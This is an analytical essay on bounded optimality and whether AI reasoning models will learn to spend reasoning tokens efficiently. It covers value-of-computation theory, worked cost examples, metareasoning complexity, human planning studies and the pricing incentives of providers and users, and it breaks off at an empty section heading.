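# Will capable AI agents spend computation optimally? Bounded optimality as a forecast

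## What it means to spend computation optimally

Bounded optimality is a standard for judging agents that have limited time and computing power. An agent meets it if its program does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environments. Artificial intelligence researchers developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s as a replacement for perfect rationality, which requires an agent always to take the action with the highest expected value. Outside trivial environments, no physical machine can finish the necessary calculations in time. Broadly, a bounded-optimal agent keeps thinking when the likely improvement to its decision outweighs the time and computing power used, and otherwise it acts.

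The standard has become relevant to everyday AI products because language models can now think for longer or shorter times. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. A reasoning model also generates reasoning tokens, in which it works through a problem before or between its answers and actions. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem, and the company bills them as ordinary output. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely.

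An effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high, lets users influence how much a model thinks but leaves much of the decision to the model. Anthropic's documentation page *Steering thinking* describes effort as soft guidance and says that Claude assesses each request, so it may answer a simple factual question without thinking but reason at length about a difficult bug. Since thinking costs money and takes time, one might forecast that more capable agents will get better at deciding how much to think, until they do it about as well as possible. Assessing that forecast requires a definition of what it means to make this decision well.

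### The value of one more piece of thinking

The basic quantity is the value of computation: the expected improvement in the agent's decision from one more piece of thinking, minus the cost of that thinking. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to 1968. In that year J. E. Matheson adapted it from the theory of what information is worth to a decision maker, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control a chess program's search. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write it in a form that fits a language model as well as a chess program:

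VOC(c, b) = E[ max over a′ of EU(a′ | b′) − max over a of EU(a | b) ] − cost(c)

Here b stands for the agent's current beliefs and c for a possible computation, such as checking a line of a proof. EU(a | b) is the expected value of action a under those beliefs. The computation will change the beliefs to some b′ that the agent cannot foresee, so the formula averages over the possibilities. It takes the expected value of the best action after the computation, then subtracts the value of the best action before it and the cost of the computation.

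Suppose an agent believes that action A is worth 0.6 and action B is worth 0.5. A computation would reveal B's true worth, which is 0.9 with probability 0.2 and 0.4 with probability 0.8. If B turns out to be worth 0.9, the agent switches to B; otherwise it keeps A and gets 0.6. The average is 0.66, so the computation is worth running if the time and other resources it uses are worth less than 0.06. The gain comes entirely from the case in which the agent switches, so a computation that could not change the choice has no value. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) gives the example of a chess player, who has no reason to work out how to beat a foolish reply that the opponent is unlikely to make.

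The agent should therefore run the computation with the highest value, update its beliefs and repeat. When no computation has positive value, it should stop computing and act.

### A worked example

Imagine that a model's chance of solving a task after t reasoning tokens is

0.9 × (1 − e^(−t/2000)).

The chance of success starts at zero, climbs steeply and levels off near 90%. Suppose success is worth $1. The price of computation (λ) is the cost of one more token, in the same units as the value of success. Suppose it is $10 per million tokens, which was the output price of GPT-6 Sol on OpenAI's enterprise rate card in October 2026.

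The first thousand tokens raise the chance of success from zero to about 35%, which is worth about 35 cents, and they cost one cent. The thousand tokens from 7,000 to 8,000 also cost one cent, but add only 1.07 percentage points, worth 1.07 cents. The next thousand add 0.65 cents of value, less than they cost. The best stopping point is where one more token adds as much expected value as it costs. After t tokens, the next one adds 0.00045 × e^(−t/2000) dollars and costs 0.00001 dollars. These are equal when e^(t/2000) = 45, which gives t = 2000 × ln 45, or about 7,600 tokens.

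If success is worth V dollars, the same reasoning gives an optimum of 2000 × ln(45V) tokens. The optimum rises slowly with the stakes, so multiplying the value of success by ten adds about 4,600 tokens. When V is below about 2.2 cents, the first token costs more than it adds in expected value, and the agent should not think at all. The optimum also falls slowly as the price of tokens rises. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists $40 per million output tokens, and at that price the optimum on this curve would be about 4,800 tokens, although a different model would have a different curve.

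| Situation | Best number of tokens | Chance of success | Cost of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success worth $1, $10 per million tokens | 7,600 | 88% | 7.6 cents |
| Success worth $10 | 12,200 | 89.8% | 12.2 cents |
| $40 per million tokens | 4,800 | 82% | 19 cents |
| Harder task (4,000 in place of 2,000 in the curve) | 12,500 | 86% | 12.5 cents |
| Success worth 2 cents | 0 | 0% | nothing |

Difficulty affects the optimal amount of thinking less simply than stakes or price do. Replacing the 2,000 in the curve with a larger number represents a task on which progress is slower. As this constant increases, the optimum rises to a peak of about 33,000 tokens, when the constant is also about 33,000, and then falls. Once the constant reaches 90,000, even the first token is not worth its price, so the optimum is zero. An agent that gives up at once on a nearly hopeless problem may therefore be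 spending its computation optimally.

The example also shows that an agent can be far from the optimal number of tokens and still collect nearly all the available value. At the optimum, the agent nets about 80 cents per task. Stopping at 6,000 tokens or continuing to 10,000 loses only about one cent of that. Halving the optimal number of tokens loses about 8 cents, and doubling it loses about 6.

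### Why looking one step ahead can stop too early

On the curve above, each extra token adds less value than the one before, so an agent can safely stop as soon as the next token isn't worth the computation. Many problems don't follow this curve. For example, half a proof may be worth nothing even when the whole proof is worth a great deal, so an agent that considers only whether the next step of thinking is worthwhile by itself would never start.

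*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul et al., 2018) illustrates the trap with an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Each computer simulation gives a noisy estimate of the damage to one city. Wrongly leaving a city in place is so harmful that one reassuring simulation may not justify cancelling its evacuation. Two or more might, but the first looks useless when judged alone.

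The same effect appears in a simpler task from the same paper. A program must predict which of two outcomes will occur. It scores +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and before answering it can request noisy pieces of evidence, each for a fixed deduction from its score. Suppose it starts with no information about how likely either outcome is. After one piece of evidence pointing to "up", the probability that "up" is correct is two thirds, and the expected score before deductions is 1/3. A second piece either agrees, which raises the expected score to 1/2, or disagrees, which leaves the program at even odds with an expected score of zero. The average over the two cases is still 1/3, so a program that looks only one step ahead stops after the first piece. But if the second piece disagrees, a third can break the tie. Planning to request a third piece only in that case raises the expected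 score to 0.4 and uses an average of four thirds of a piece beyond the first. The plan is worthwhile if the deduction per piece is less than 0.05.

The full value of a computation therefore has to include what the agent could do next. This makes metareasoning, which means deciding what to think about and when to stop thinking, a sequential decision problem. In Callaway and colleagues' description, the states are the agent's possible beliefs, and at each step the agent either runs one of the available computations or stops deliberating. Each computation carries a penalty, and stopping gives a reward equal to the expected value of the best action under the agent's current beliefs. The value of a computation is then the improvement from running it and continuing optimally, minus the penalties for everything the agent goes on to run.

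Hay and colleagues proved that whenever one-step lookahead would continue thinking, the optimal policy would too, so the one-step rule can stop too early but never continues when it should stop. They also proved that the optimal policy runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Individual runs can exceed this limit. In one of their examples, the optimal policy keeps sampling for as long as the evidence remains nearly balanced, and this can last for any length of time, with a small chance that shrinks as the length grows. A single very long deliberation is therefore weak evidence that an agent thinks badly.

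Callaway and colleagues built a method that learns when to stop computing. The true value of a computation lies between the gain if the agent had to act immediately afterwards and the gain from knowing everything, both of which are easier to calculate. The method learns by trial and error how to weight these two quantities and the cost. On the prediction task, it beat the one-step rule by 7% to 36%, depending on the cost of evidence, wherever more than one piece was worth gathering. On choices among two to five options, with costs per computation between 0.0001 and 0.1, the learned policy scored 0.654 on average against a true optimum of 0.660. The one-step rule scored 0.60, and a policy that always computed for as long as the rules allowed scored 0.20, so too much computation did far more damage there than too little. An off-the-shelf deep reinforcement learning algorithm reached only 0.58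 after five million training steps. The result concerns a toy problem and a method from 2018, so it is weak evidence about current models, but it does show that a reward with the right cost in it does not guarantee the right policy.

### The regress, and judging whole programs

These calculations leave out the time it takes to work out the value of a computation, which is itself a computation. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) illustrates the resulting regress with a person deciding how much to save for retirement. The basic problem is to choose an amount. Since deliberation takes time, a fuller description of the problem would include the choice among ways of deliberating about the amount. But the person might also deliberate about that choice, which takes time too, so the description needs another level, and then another. Each level corrects an omission in the one below,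 but the computation needed to solve the problems grows rapidly, and they look less and less like anything a person with limited time faces.

The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), saw the regress as a sign that earlier researchers had been optimising the wrong thing. Perfect rationality requires the best action. Calculative rationality is weaker and requires only that the agent eventually produce the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program could meet this standard while taking 10^50 times too long to move. Metalevel rationality requires the best sequence of computations leading to each action. This is closer to what a limited agent needs, but it ignores the computation needed to choose that sequence, and choosing it is often harder than solving the original problem.

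Their alternative is to judge programs. A designer controls the program, and the program produces every action and every computation, including any computation about how long to think. Their definition of a bounded-optimal agent is that it runs the program

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, **E**).

M is the machine and L_M is the set of programs it can run. **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability. V(l, M, **E**) is the average value of what happens when program l runs on M in those environments. A program in L_M is bounded-optimal if no other program in L_M has a higher average value.

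The definition needs no separate penalty for thinking time, because the world carries on while the program computes. In tournament chess, a program that searches for the perfect move until its clock runs out loses the game, and the loss lowers V. Time spent deciding how long to think comes off the same clock, which ends the regress. A bounded-optimal program also always exists. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, although their number runs to about twenty million digits, and at least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament play, though nobody knows which. The best program need not do any metareasoning, and will follow a fixed habit if that gives better results than carefully estimating the value of each computation.

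Russell and Subramanian worked out the best program for a machine that sorts mail. The machine reads the postal code on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives, at an unpredictable time. It can run neural networks of different sizes. The slower networks are more accurate, and accuracy rises with running time along a curve of the same general shape as the success curve above. Because letters arrive at random, the best program runs a sequence of networks from fast to slow, so that it usually has an answer ready when the next letter arrives. If each second of running time instead reduced the value of an answer by a fixed amount, the best program would be the single network with the highest accuracy after that deduction, as in the worked example. At about six letters a minute, the rate at which both designs did best, the sequence outperformed the best single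 network by about 7% on the same hardware.

Such proofs are possible because the machine is simple. Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to reach in larger spaces of programs, and they proposed a weaker, asymptotic version, in which a program may need a machine faster by some constant factor to match the best program on the original machine.

### Good programs that think badly in particular cases

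Bounded optimality concerns average performance over environments, so a bounded optimal program can still handle an individual case badly. For example, the mail sorter runs its fast network before its slow one, and sometimes the next letter arrives just before the slow network finishes. A program that skipped the fast network would have finished in time and given a better answer for that letter, even though it does worse on average.

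In Thorstad's example, a traveller looks for a hotel room under $150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and breakfast included, and books the first that qualifies. This is a sensible way to avoid an evening of comparing hotels, but the traveller may reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then book a barely adequate one for just under $150, a choice they would probably reverse on reflection. The economist Frank Knight accepted this paradox in 1921, writing that it is rational to be irrational when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth.

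Russell and Thorstad disagree about how to describe such cases. Russell holds that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, and that we can ask only which configuration would do best on average. Thorstad thinks this discards too much and prefers to assess the procedure and the action separately, so that a good procedure can produce a bad choice. On either view, one wasteful chain of reasoning or one hasty answer cannot show that an agent's program falls short of bounded optimality. A pattern of waste across many tasks is better evidence, if another program on the same machine could avoid the waste without losing more elsewhere.

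### Three strengths of the forecast

"Capable agents will spend computation optimally" could mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that agents will change their token use in the right direction, thinking more when success is worth more, thinking less when tokens cost more, and adjusting appropriately to difficulty. One can test this by changing a single factor and observing whether token use moves as it should. OpenAI already says that its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks, which is part of the claim. But this test is weak because it ignores the size of the change. In the worked example, a tenfold increase in stakes justifies about 60% more tokens, yet an agent that used 5% more, or ten times as many, would also pass. The right direction is also less obvious for difficulty, because an agent should sometimes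 give up sooner on a harder task.

A stronger claim is that agents will spend close to the optimal amount of computation. Testing it requires an estimate of how a model's success rises with spending on each kind of task, a value for success, a price for tokens, and a definition of "close". In the worked example, an agent that used 10,000 tokens would exceed the optimal number by more than 30% but get only about 1% less value. The excess tokens matter for predicting an agent's bills or response times, while the lost value matters for predicting how well it will do. The small loss also suggests that pressure towards the exact optimum may be weak once an agent is near it.

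The strongest claim is that the whole program will be bounded-optimal. The worked example treats the success curve as fixed and covers only the choice of where to stop on it. A better program might have a better curve, because it considers more promising ideas first or keeps track of what it has ruled out. An agent could therefore stop at exactly the right point on every task and still be far from bounded-optimal. A bounded-optimal program might also stop at visibly poor moments on some tasks, if a more accurate stopping rule would use more computation than it saved.

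For a language-model agent, the strongest claim also depends on where one draws the line between machine and program. A natural choice is to count the hardware and the neural network's design as the machine, and the network's learned parameters and the harness (the software around the model that gives it tools, limits and instructions) as the program. Bounded optimality then means that no other parameters or harness would do better on the same hardware across the same range of tasks. No experiment can compare an agent with every such alternative, but an experiment can refute the claim by finding one that does better. Each new model that scores higher with the same design and no more computation shows that its predecessor was not boundedly optimal.

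## Why strong optimisation might produce such agents, and where the argument can fail

One reason to expect capable agents to use computation well comes from a more general claim about optimisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made it in two short articles for Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. The articles are mainly about coherence, which means having beliefs and preferences that fit together as probability theory and decision theory require. Applied to computation, the argument runs:

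1. Agents powerful enough to matter greatly will have undergone strong and general optimisation.
2. Such optimisation removes losses that are cheap to notice and cheap to avoid.
3. Wasted computation is a loss of this kind.
4. Powerful agents will therefore waste little computation.

### From optimisation to the absence of obvious waste

In Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect powerful agents to be highly optimised, either of which would be enough. The practical ways of building such an agent involve a great deal of optimisation, and a powerful agent would probably optimise itself further. He put the probability of this premise at 75%. It could be false, for example, if builders made a system powerful by running known algorithms with large amounts of computing power, and somehow prevented it from modifying itself or creating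 other agents.

Readers disagreed about what the premise means. One thought it more than 95% likely on a natural reading, because nobody finds a powerful agent by chance. The same reader thought Yudkowsky's counterexample supported the premise, because known algorithms are already highly optimised. Dijkstra's algorithm, for instance, finds the shortest path through a network very efficiently. But it matters here what the optimisation was for, because an algorithm can be efficient at every step of a search even if nobody has optimised how long to search.

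The premise about losses comes from Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and that will pay $50 for a taxi to a city it prefers. After three rides it is back where it started and $150 poorer. Yudkowsky expects almost any strong optimisation process to eliminate such loops, even if nobody is trying to make the agent rational. The programmers would object to the wasted money, reinforcement learning would favour versions of the agent that didn't waste it, and the agent itself might notice the loss.

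Yudkowsky thinks perfect coherence would take too much computation, so he considers two weaker conclusions about optimised agents. The first is that they will obey some bounded form of rationality, which he finds plausible, though he admits a "large gap" over what that form would be. The second is that humans will be unable to predict any specific, large violation of coherence. If a violation is simple enough for a human to foresee, the agent has enough computation to foresee it too, and if it does serious damage, the agent has reason to remove it. He would base any practical use of the argument on this second conclusion.

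At most, the argument supports the conclusion that strong optimisation produces agents without conspicuous waste. It does not establish that they are boundedly optimal, because eliminating every program that some easily computed alternative beats is much easier than finding a program that no alternative beats. An agent could have no waste that anyone can point to and still use ten times as much computation as the best program would.

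Wasted computation can be hard to detect unless it is extreme, such as checking the same sum twenty times. In the worked example, an agent that uses 10,000 tokens instead of the optimal 7,600 loses only about a cent per task, while a single attempt is worth either a dollar or nothing. Telling this agent from an optimal one by their results, with ordinary statistical confidence, would take about 8,000 attempts by each. If it used twice the optimal number of tokens, about 250 attempts each would be enough. Training involves huge numbers of attempts, but it spreads them over many kinds of task, each with its own curve.

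Yudkowsky notes that a predictable form of incoherence could persist if it did so little damage that removing it was not worth even a tiny amount of computing power. Moderate overthinking or underthinking (using more or less computation on a task than its value justifies) could persist for the same reason.

### Optimisation for the wrong thing, or only nearby

Optimisation removes a loss only if the loss affects the quantity being optimised. Arbital's article on coherence also allows that a process might produce a very capable agent without removing some particular flaw, and that the flaw would last if the agent itself tolerated it. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers could leave wasted thinking in place. Suppose the reward in the worked example is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no deduction for tokens. Every extra token slightly raises the expected reward, so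 the best policy is to keep thinking until it reaches some outside limit. With a limit of 30,000 tokens, the agent would succeed 90% of the time instead of 88%, but the net value per task would fall from 80 cents to 60. Stronger optimisation would then increase the waste, and an agent that had come to value only success would have no reason to correct it. Real training rewards have further flaws, but this one is enough to defeat the argument unless something else penalises extra thinking.

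An agent can also become powerful without being efficient. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, points out that Kasparov used about as much power as a light bulb and could evaluate perhaps three moves a second, while Deep Blue used vastly more energy and examined vastly more moves. This is close to Yudkowsky's case of applying large amounts of computing power to known algorithms. Language models partly resemble it, since an operator can often get better results from the same model by paying for more tokens or attempts.

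Suppose instead that the reward includes exactly the right price of computation. Training still has to find a good program. Russell and Subramanian proved an encouraging result for simple machines like their mail sorter, whose programs run a sequence of decision rules. A learning algorithm first finds a good rule for each possible running time. If each rule is within ε of the best available, and the estimate of each rule's quality is accurate to within ε_q, the program built from them satisfies

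V(l_opt) − V(l) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

with high probability. For suitable families of rules, the amount of training data needed grows only polynomially as the permitted errors shrink. As Russell and Subramanian put it, the theorem mainly illustrates how learning can converge on a bounded-optimal design.

The proof relies on learning each rule separately and then calculating the best sequence. Training a language model instead adjusts all its parameters together, in small steps that each tend to raise the reward. Such a local search can settle on a program that no small change improves, even if a very different program would be much better. For instance, an agent might save computation by recording which ideas have failed and consulting the record later. But writing the record uses tokens, and neither habit helps without the other. This concern is real, since the standard deep reinforcement learning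 algorithm fell short on Callaway and colleagues' toy problem.

### When deciding what to think about is the harder problem

An agent might try to avoid such traps by explicitly calculating how best to use its thinking time. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) proved that this calculation can be very hard even when each piece of thinking is simple and its effects are well understood.

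In their example, a newspaper company must plan delivery routes for three cities overnight. It has a default plan for each city, which a computer can improve if given time, and it knows exactly how much it would save for each hour spent on each city. With five hours, the best schedule spends three on the first city and two on the second, saving 2.5 units of money. With six hours, the best schedule spends all six on the third city, saving 4. The extra hour changes the whole schedule because work on the third city saves money only after a long delay.

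Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the general version of this problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide, given the savings curves, a total amount of time and a target, whether any division of the time reaches the target. Computer scientists generally believe that no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The result holds even if each curve consists of straight segments. However, it shows NP-completeness only in the weak sense, which leaves open the possibility of fast algorithms when the numbers involved are not too large. The problem also becomes easy if every curve shows diminishing returns throughout, as the success curve in the worked example does. Conitzer and Sandholm think this condition usually fails, because many algorithms have a set-up phase that produces no improvement, or get stuck and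 then make progress again after switching methods.

Choosing what to think about is also hard when an agent is uncertain what the thinking will reveal. In another of their examples, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three sites, and has time to test only two of them. Its best plan is to test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold next, because copper is worth less than silver and could no longer change its choice. If it finds no silver, it should test for copper. With many options, deciding whether a best plan could begin with a given test is NP-hard, even when each option allows at most one test, each test has two outcomes, and the final values are only −1, 0 or 1.

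The third problem is choosing questions to identify the true state of the world. Deciding whether some plan with a limited number of questions reaches a target expected value is NP-hard, even if each state allows only one answer to each question. If a state allows several answers to a question, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which researchers believe is harder still.

Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, considers an agent that chooses at each moment between following its current plan and pausing to improve it, while the world may change during the pause, as when a Mars rover faces an approaching sandstorm. Lin proved that finding the best policy for pausing takes at most polynomially longer than running the planning algorithm to completion. This doesn't contradict the results above, because the proof works by running the planning algorithm to completion and recording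 every stage, so the agent may have solved its original problem before it finds out how long to spend on it. The agent would also need to know in advance how the algorithm will progress. Lin therefore calls optimal metareasoning impractical and uses approximations, which assume that the agent will never pause to think again but reconsider whether to pause at every step. These performed well in tests on several artificial problems, especially where good timing could make a large difference.

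None of this rules out a bounded-optimal program, which need not solve any of these problems exactly. The hardness results also concern worst cases, not typical ones, and Conitzer and Sandholm say they are not arguing against metareasoning. But the results make it unlikely that an agent will divide its thinking optimally on every task, because the calculation would often take more computation than it saved. The best program will probably use approximations, and an observer with more time will be able to find cases where they fail.

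### Optimality on a faster machine

Russell and Subramanian's weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, resembles the way computer scientists compare algorithms, where a method that takes twice as long as another can still count as equally good. In the version that uses average performance, a program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal on machine M if there is some constant k such that

V(l, kM, **E**) ≥ V(l′, M, **E**) for every program l′.

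Here kM is the same machine made k times faster, or given k times as much memory. The program may be inferior on M, but for some fixed k it does at least as well on kM as any program does on M. A worst-case version compares programs by their lowest value across environments at each level of complexity, and requires the inequality to hold only above some level.

One advantage of this weaker standard is that a single program can meet it under many kinds of time pressure. Russell and Subramanian construct such a program by running, in order, a series of programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. In their example, three rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten seconds. The best program on the original machine runs the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule, for an average value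 of 0.25. The all-purpose program runs the 2-second rule twice and then the 7-second rule. On a machine four times as fast, it averages about 0.55, which easily meets the standard. The best program on the faster machine would average about 0.58, because it would skip the second run of the 2-second rule, which adds nothing.

With k equal to 4, an asymptotically bounded optimal program may therefore need four times the computing power to match the best program, which could mean a much larger bill or a much longer wait. If k had no limit, the definition would rule out almost nothing, since even an extremely slow program for perfect chess could qualify on a fast enough machine. Russell and Subramanian consider the standard useful only if k is not enormous. We could use it to forecast that an agent's methods will be broadly sound, but not how many tokens the agent will use.

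Even under the weaker standard, an agent also cannot be relied on to stop at the right time unless it has some information about how much delay reduces the value of its result. If each second reduces that value by a fixed amount, the right stopping point for the all-purpose program depends on that amount. Russell and Subramanian solve this by giving the program a target quality at which to stop, or a signal when the deadline arrives.

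### Human planning as a test case

Thinking uses energy and takes time from other activities, and humans are the best-studied example of a mind shaped by these constraints. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) proposes explaining human thought by assuming that it makes the best use of limited computation, which cognitive scientists call resource rationality. Researchers specify the problem a person faces, the mental operations available and the resources each one uses, then derive the best strategy and compare it with behaviour. The method assumes that evolution and learning have adapted the mind well.

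The method can make an apparent mistake look sensible. People overestimate the probability of dramatic events such as shark attacks. Griffiths suggests that they judge an action by imagining a few of its possible outcomes. If they imagined outcomes as often as they occur, they might consider dozens and still miss a rare fatal one. With a small sample, their judgement is most reliable if they imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how good or bad it is. This overstates the probability of extreme events but makes a disastrous choice less likely.

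A team that included Lieder and Griffiths tested the approach on planning. Participants chose a three-step route for a cartoon spider moving through a web. Each location on the web hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, and participants could click to reveal it before moving, but each click caused a three-second delay. The clicks made their planning visible, so the team could compare it with the strategy that best balances points against the delays from clicking.

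In the first experiment, 95 people earned an average of 4.9 points more per round than they would have by clicking at random, and 0.9 points fewer than they could have earned with the best strategy and the same number of clicks. The next experiment, with 298 people, varied whether the largest gains and losses were at the beginning of each route, at the end, or anywhere. The best order of exploration differed between these versions, and people's clicks changed accordingly. Across the project, the optimal model predicted behaviour better than flexible combinations of known heuristics in seven of eight environments.

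The best model did not fit participants' behaviour perfectly. When it rated looking near the start of a route and looking further along it equally, participants strongly preferred to start at the beginning. They examined points in forward order 92% of the time, against 76% for the model. This did little harm to their performance. Participants' decisions to stop planning also depended less than the model's on how far the best route was ahead of the next best.

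These experiments are better evidence of what people think about than of how much they think. The shortfall of 0.9 points is measured against the best strategy for the same number of clicks, so it cannot show whether each person made the right number of clicks. The team inferred the cost of a click from behaviour rather than measuring what three seconds of waiting was worth to each participant. Critics could object that almost any behaviour looks optimal for some choice of cost. Participants also had repeated practice and immediate feedback, which many real decisions lack.

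*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) lists models that apply the same approach to how people select strategies, control their attention and effort, and search their memories. In the memory model, the feeling of knowing something helps people continue a search that is likely to succeed and abandon one that is not.

Critics reply that some human failings do not look like ways to save computation. People sometimes hold a cherished belief more strongly after seeing evidence against it, as when a cult's predicted end of the world fails to arrive. Becoming more certain does not obviously take less computation than becoming slightly less certain. Haas and Klein (2020), in *Holistic resource-rational analysis*, object that the method considers mental processes separately, although they compete for shared resources over the course of a task, a lifetime and the evolution of a species.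 A strategy that looks efficient alone might therefore be wasteful for the mind as a whole. The need for training is also some evidence of waste. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* derives optimal planning strategies in order to teach them to people, which would be pointless if people already used them.

Defenders of the approach concede a good deal to critics. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod raised the human taste for too much sugar and fat, Griffiths answered that he did not claim limited computation explains all suboptimal behaviour. *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality* (Colombo, 2020) accepts the approach as a way of studying the mind but not as a standard for judging how rational people are. *Advancing Rational Analysis to the Algorithmic Level* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020), a response to Colombo and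 other critics, describes the approach as a methodological advance, useful in part for finding out how people's thinking could improve. Assuming optimality is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses, but its usefulness does not establish that minds are optimal. The planning experiments support the narrower conclusion that people can explore efficiently in small problems with clear feedback.

### From evolved brains to trained models

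The human evidence applies only partly to trained models. Thinking inevitably uses an animal's energy and time, but training discourages extra tokens only if they lower the model's reward, either through an explicit deduction or because a limit cuts the model off before it can answer. The developer pays for the data centre's electricity, but this cost doesn't affect the training algorithm unless the developer builds it into the reward or a length limit. Evolution is therefore weak evidence about a training process that leaves this cost out.

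The influence of past environments probably carries over better to AI models. People searched forwards in a game that did not reward it. The planning team suggested that this was a habit, formed because searching forwards usually works in natural settings, where people often cannot see the possible destinations in advance. A model could likewise learn an amount of thinking that suits its training tasks and keep to it when the stakes or the price of tokens change.

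There is also direct evidence that artificial networks can learn to use computation sparingly. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to choose among two or three items of unknown value. At each step the network could choose an item or take a "mental action", which gave it a noisy estimate of one item's value. Every mental action reduced its reward, and switching to a different item reduced it further. They trained the network with policy gradients, a standard reinforcement learning method that improves a network through small adjustments.

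Like the optimal strategy, the network learned to examine the items it was most uncertain about and, with three items, to stop examining the worst one and concentrate on the best two. Chen and colleagues could also decode the estimates and confidence levels that an ideal reasoner would track, almost perfectly, from the network's internal activity. They froze the network's parameters after training, so it adjusted its computation to each new choice without further learning.

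This shows that local search can find a good policy for thinking, at least in a small problem where the reward includes a penalty for every mental action. A language model has a much harder task because it must generate useful thoughts itself instead of requesting them from a separate module, and the number of possible thoughts is practically unlimited.

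## Who pays for an agent's computation and who controls it

The person who wants a language model to do a task may not be the one who pays the bill, and the company that runs the model pays for the chips. These parties therefore face different cost pressures, some of which favor more or less thinking than would suit the user.

### What each party gains from longer thinking

Let p(t) be the chance of success after t reasoning tokens, V the value of success to the user, P the price the user pays per token, and c the provider's cost of generating one. A user billed per token gains

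U(t) = V × p(t) − P × t

from each task. On the success curve from the worked example, with V at $1 and P at $10 per million tokens, this payoff peaks at about 7,600 tokens.

The provider earns (P − c) × t from the same task. If the price exceeds the cost, this grows with every token, so a provider that considered only the current task would want the model to think for as long as possible. The main restraint is that customers who get poor value take their work elsewhere. If they bring N tasks, and N rises with their payoff, the provider's total profit is

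(P − c) × t × N(U(t)).

Near the user's optimum, a few extra tokens barely reduce U and drive away almost no work, but each one adds to the provider's margin. The provider therefore prefers more thinking than the user does, as long as the price per token is fixed and demand responds smoothly. Even if a 1% fall in customers' payoff drove away 10% of the work, the provider's profit on this curve would peak at about 10,400 tokens, where it would be about 16% higher than at 7,600 tokens. The user would lose about 1.3 cents per task.

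This incentive weakens if customers compare the whole bill for a finished task, because the provider can then have the model think less and charge more per token. Provider and customer together gain most if the model thinks until the next token is worth no more than c. With c at $5 per million tokens, that happens at 9,000 tokens, which is more than the customer would buy at $10, so the optimum depends on whether one uses c or the customer's price.

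The provider's cost also depends on how busy its chips are. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. When a provider has no spare capacity, extra tokens for one customer displace tokens for another, so the provider no longer gains from longer thinking. A provider that sells below cost to attract customers loses money on every token and wants agents to think less.

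Under a flat subscription, the user pays nothing for an extra token, so their payoff is simply V × p(t). It keeps rising until a usage limit or their own patience stops them. The provider still pays c per token, and its reason to let the model think at all is that satisfied subscribers renew. If each success adds W dollars to the fees it can expect, it gains

W × p(t) − c × t

per task. It will choose less thinking than a user billed per token would whenever W/c is smaller than V/P. If a success is worth $1 to the user but only 5 cents in expected renewals, and c is again $5 per million tokens, the provider's best choice is about 3,000 tokens. The model then succeeds 70% of the time instead of 88%.

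| Party | Payoff | Best number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| User billed per token | V × p(t) − P × t | 7,600 |
| Provider earning a margin per token, with very sensitive customers | (P − c) × t × N(U(t)) | 10,400 |
| Provider selling a flat subscription | W × p(t) − c × t | 3,000 |
| Subscriber who never reaches the usage limit | V × p(t) | as many as patience allows |

A subscriber who expects to reach the usage limit does have a reason to save tokens, since tokens spent on one task are unavailable for the next. Users also spend time waiting, which can be worth more than the tokens. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that users can make Claude Fable 5.2 two and a half times as fast by paying $80 per million output tokens instead of $40. If the standard version produces 50 tokens a second, an illustrative figure, a million tokens take about five and a half hours. The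 faster version then saves about 3.3 hours for an extra $40, or $12 per hour saved. For someone who sits waiting and values their time at $30 an hour, the delay from a million standard tokens costs about $167, roughly four times as much as the tokens. The delay may cost nothing if the agent works overnight.

In many companies the person using the model doesn't pay for it. The Straits Times opinion article *Goodbye to tokenmaxxing and hello to token efficiency* (2026) describes firms that tracked how heavily their staff used tokens, on the theory that more was better. Employees who look good by using tokens benefit from using more, even when the extra computation is useless. The article also reports that Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and then set limits on use. Such limits come late and cap total use, so they give little information about which computation was wasteful.

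### Why buyers cannot easily judge what they bought

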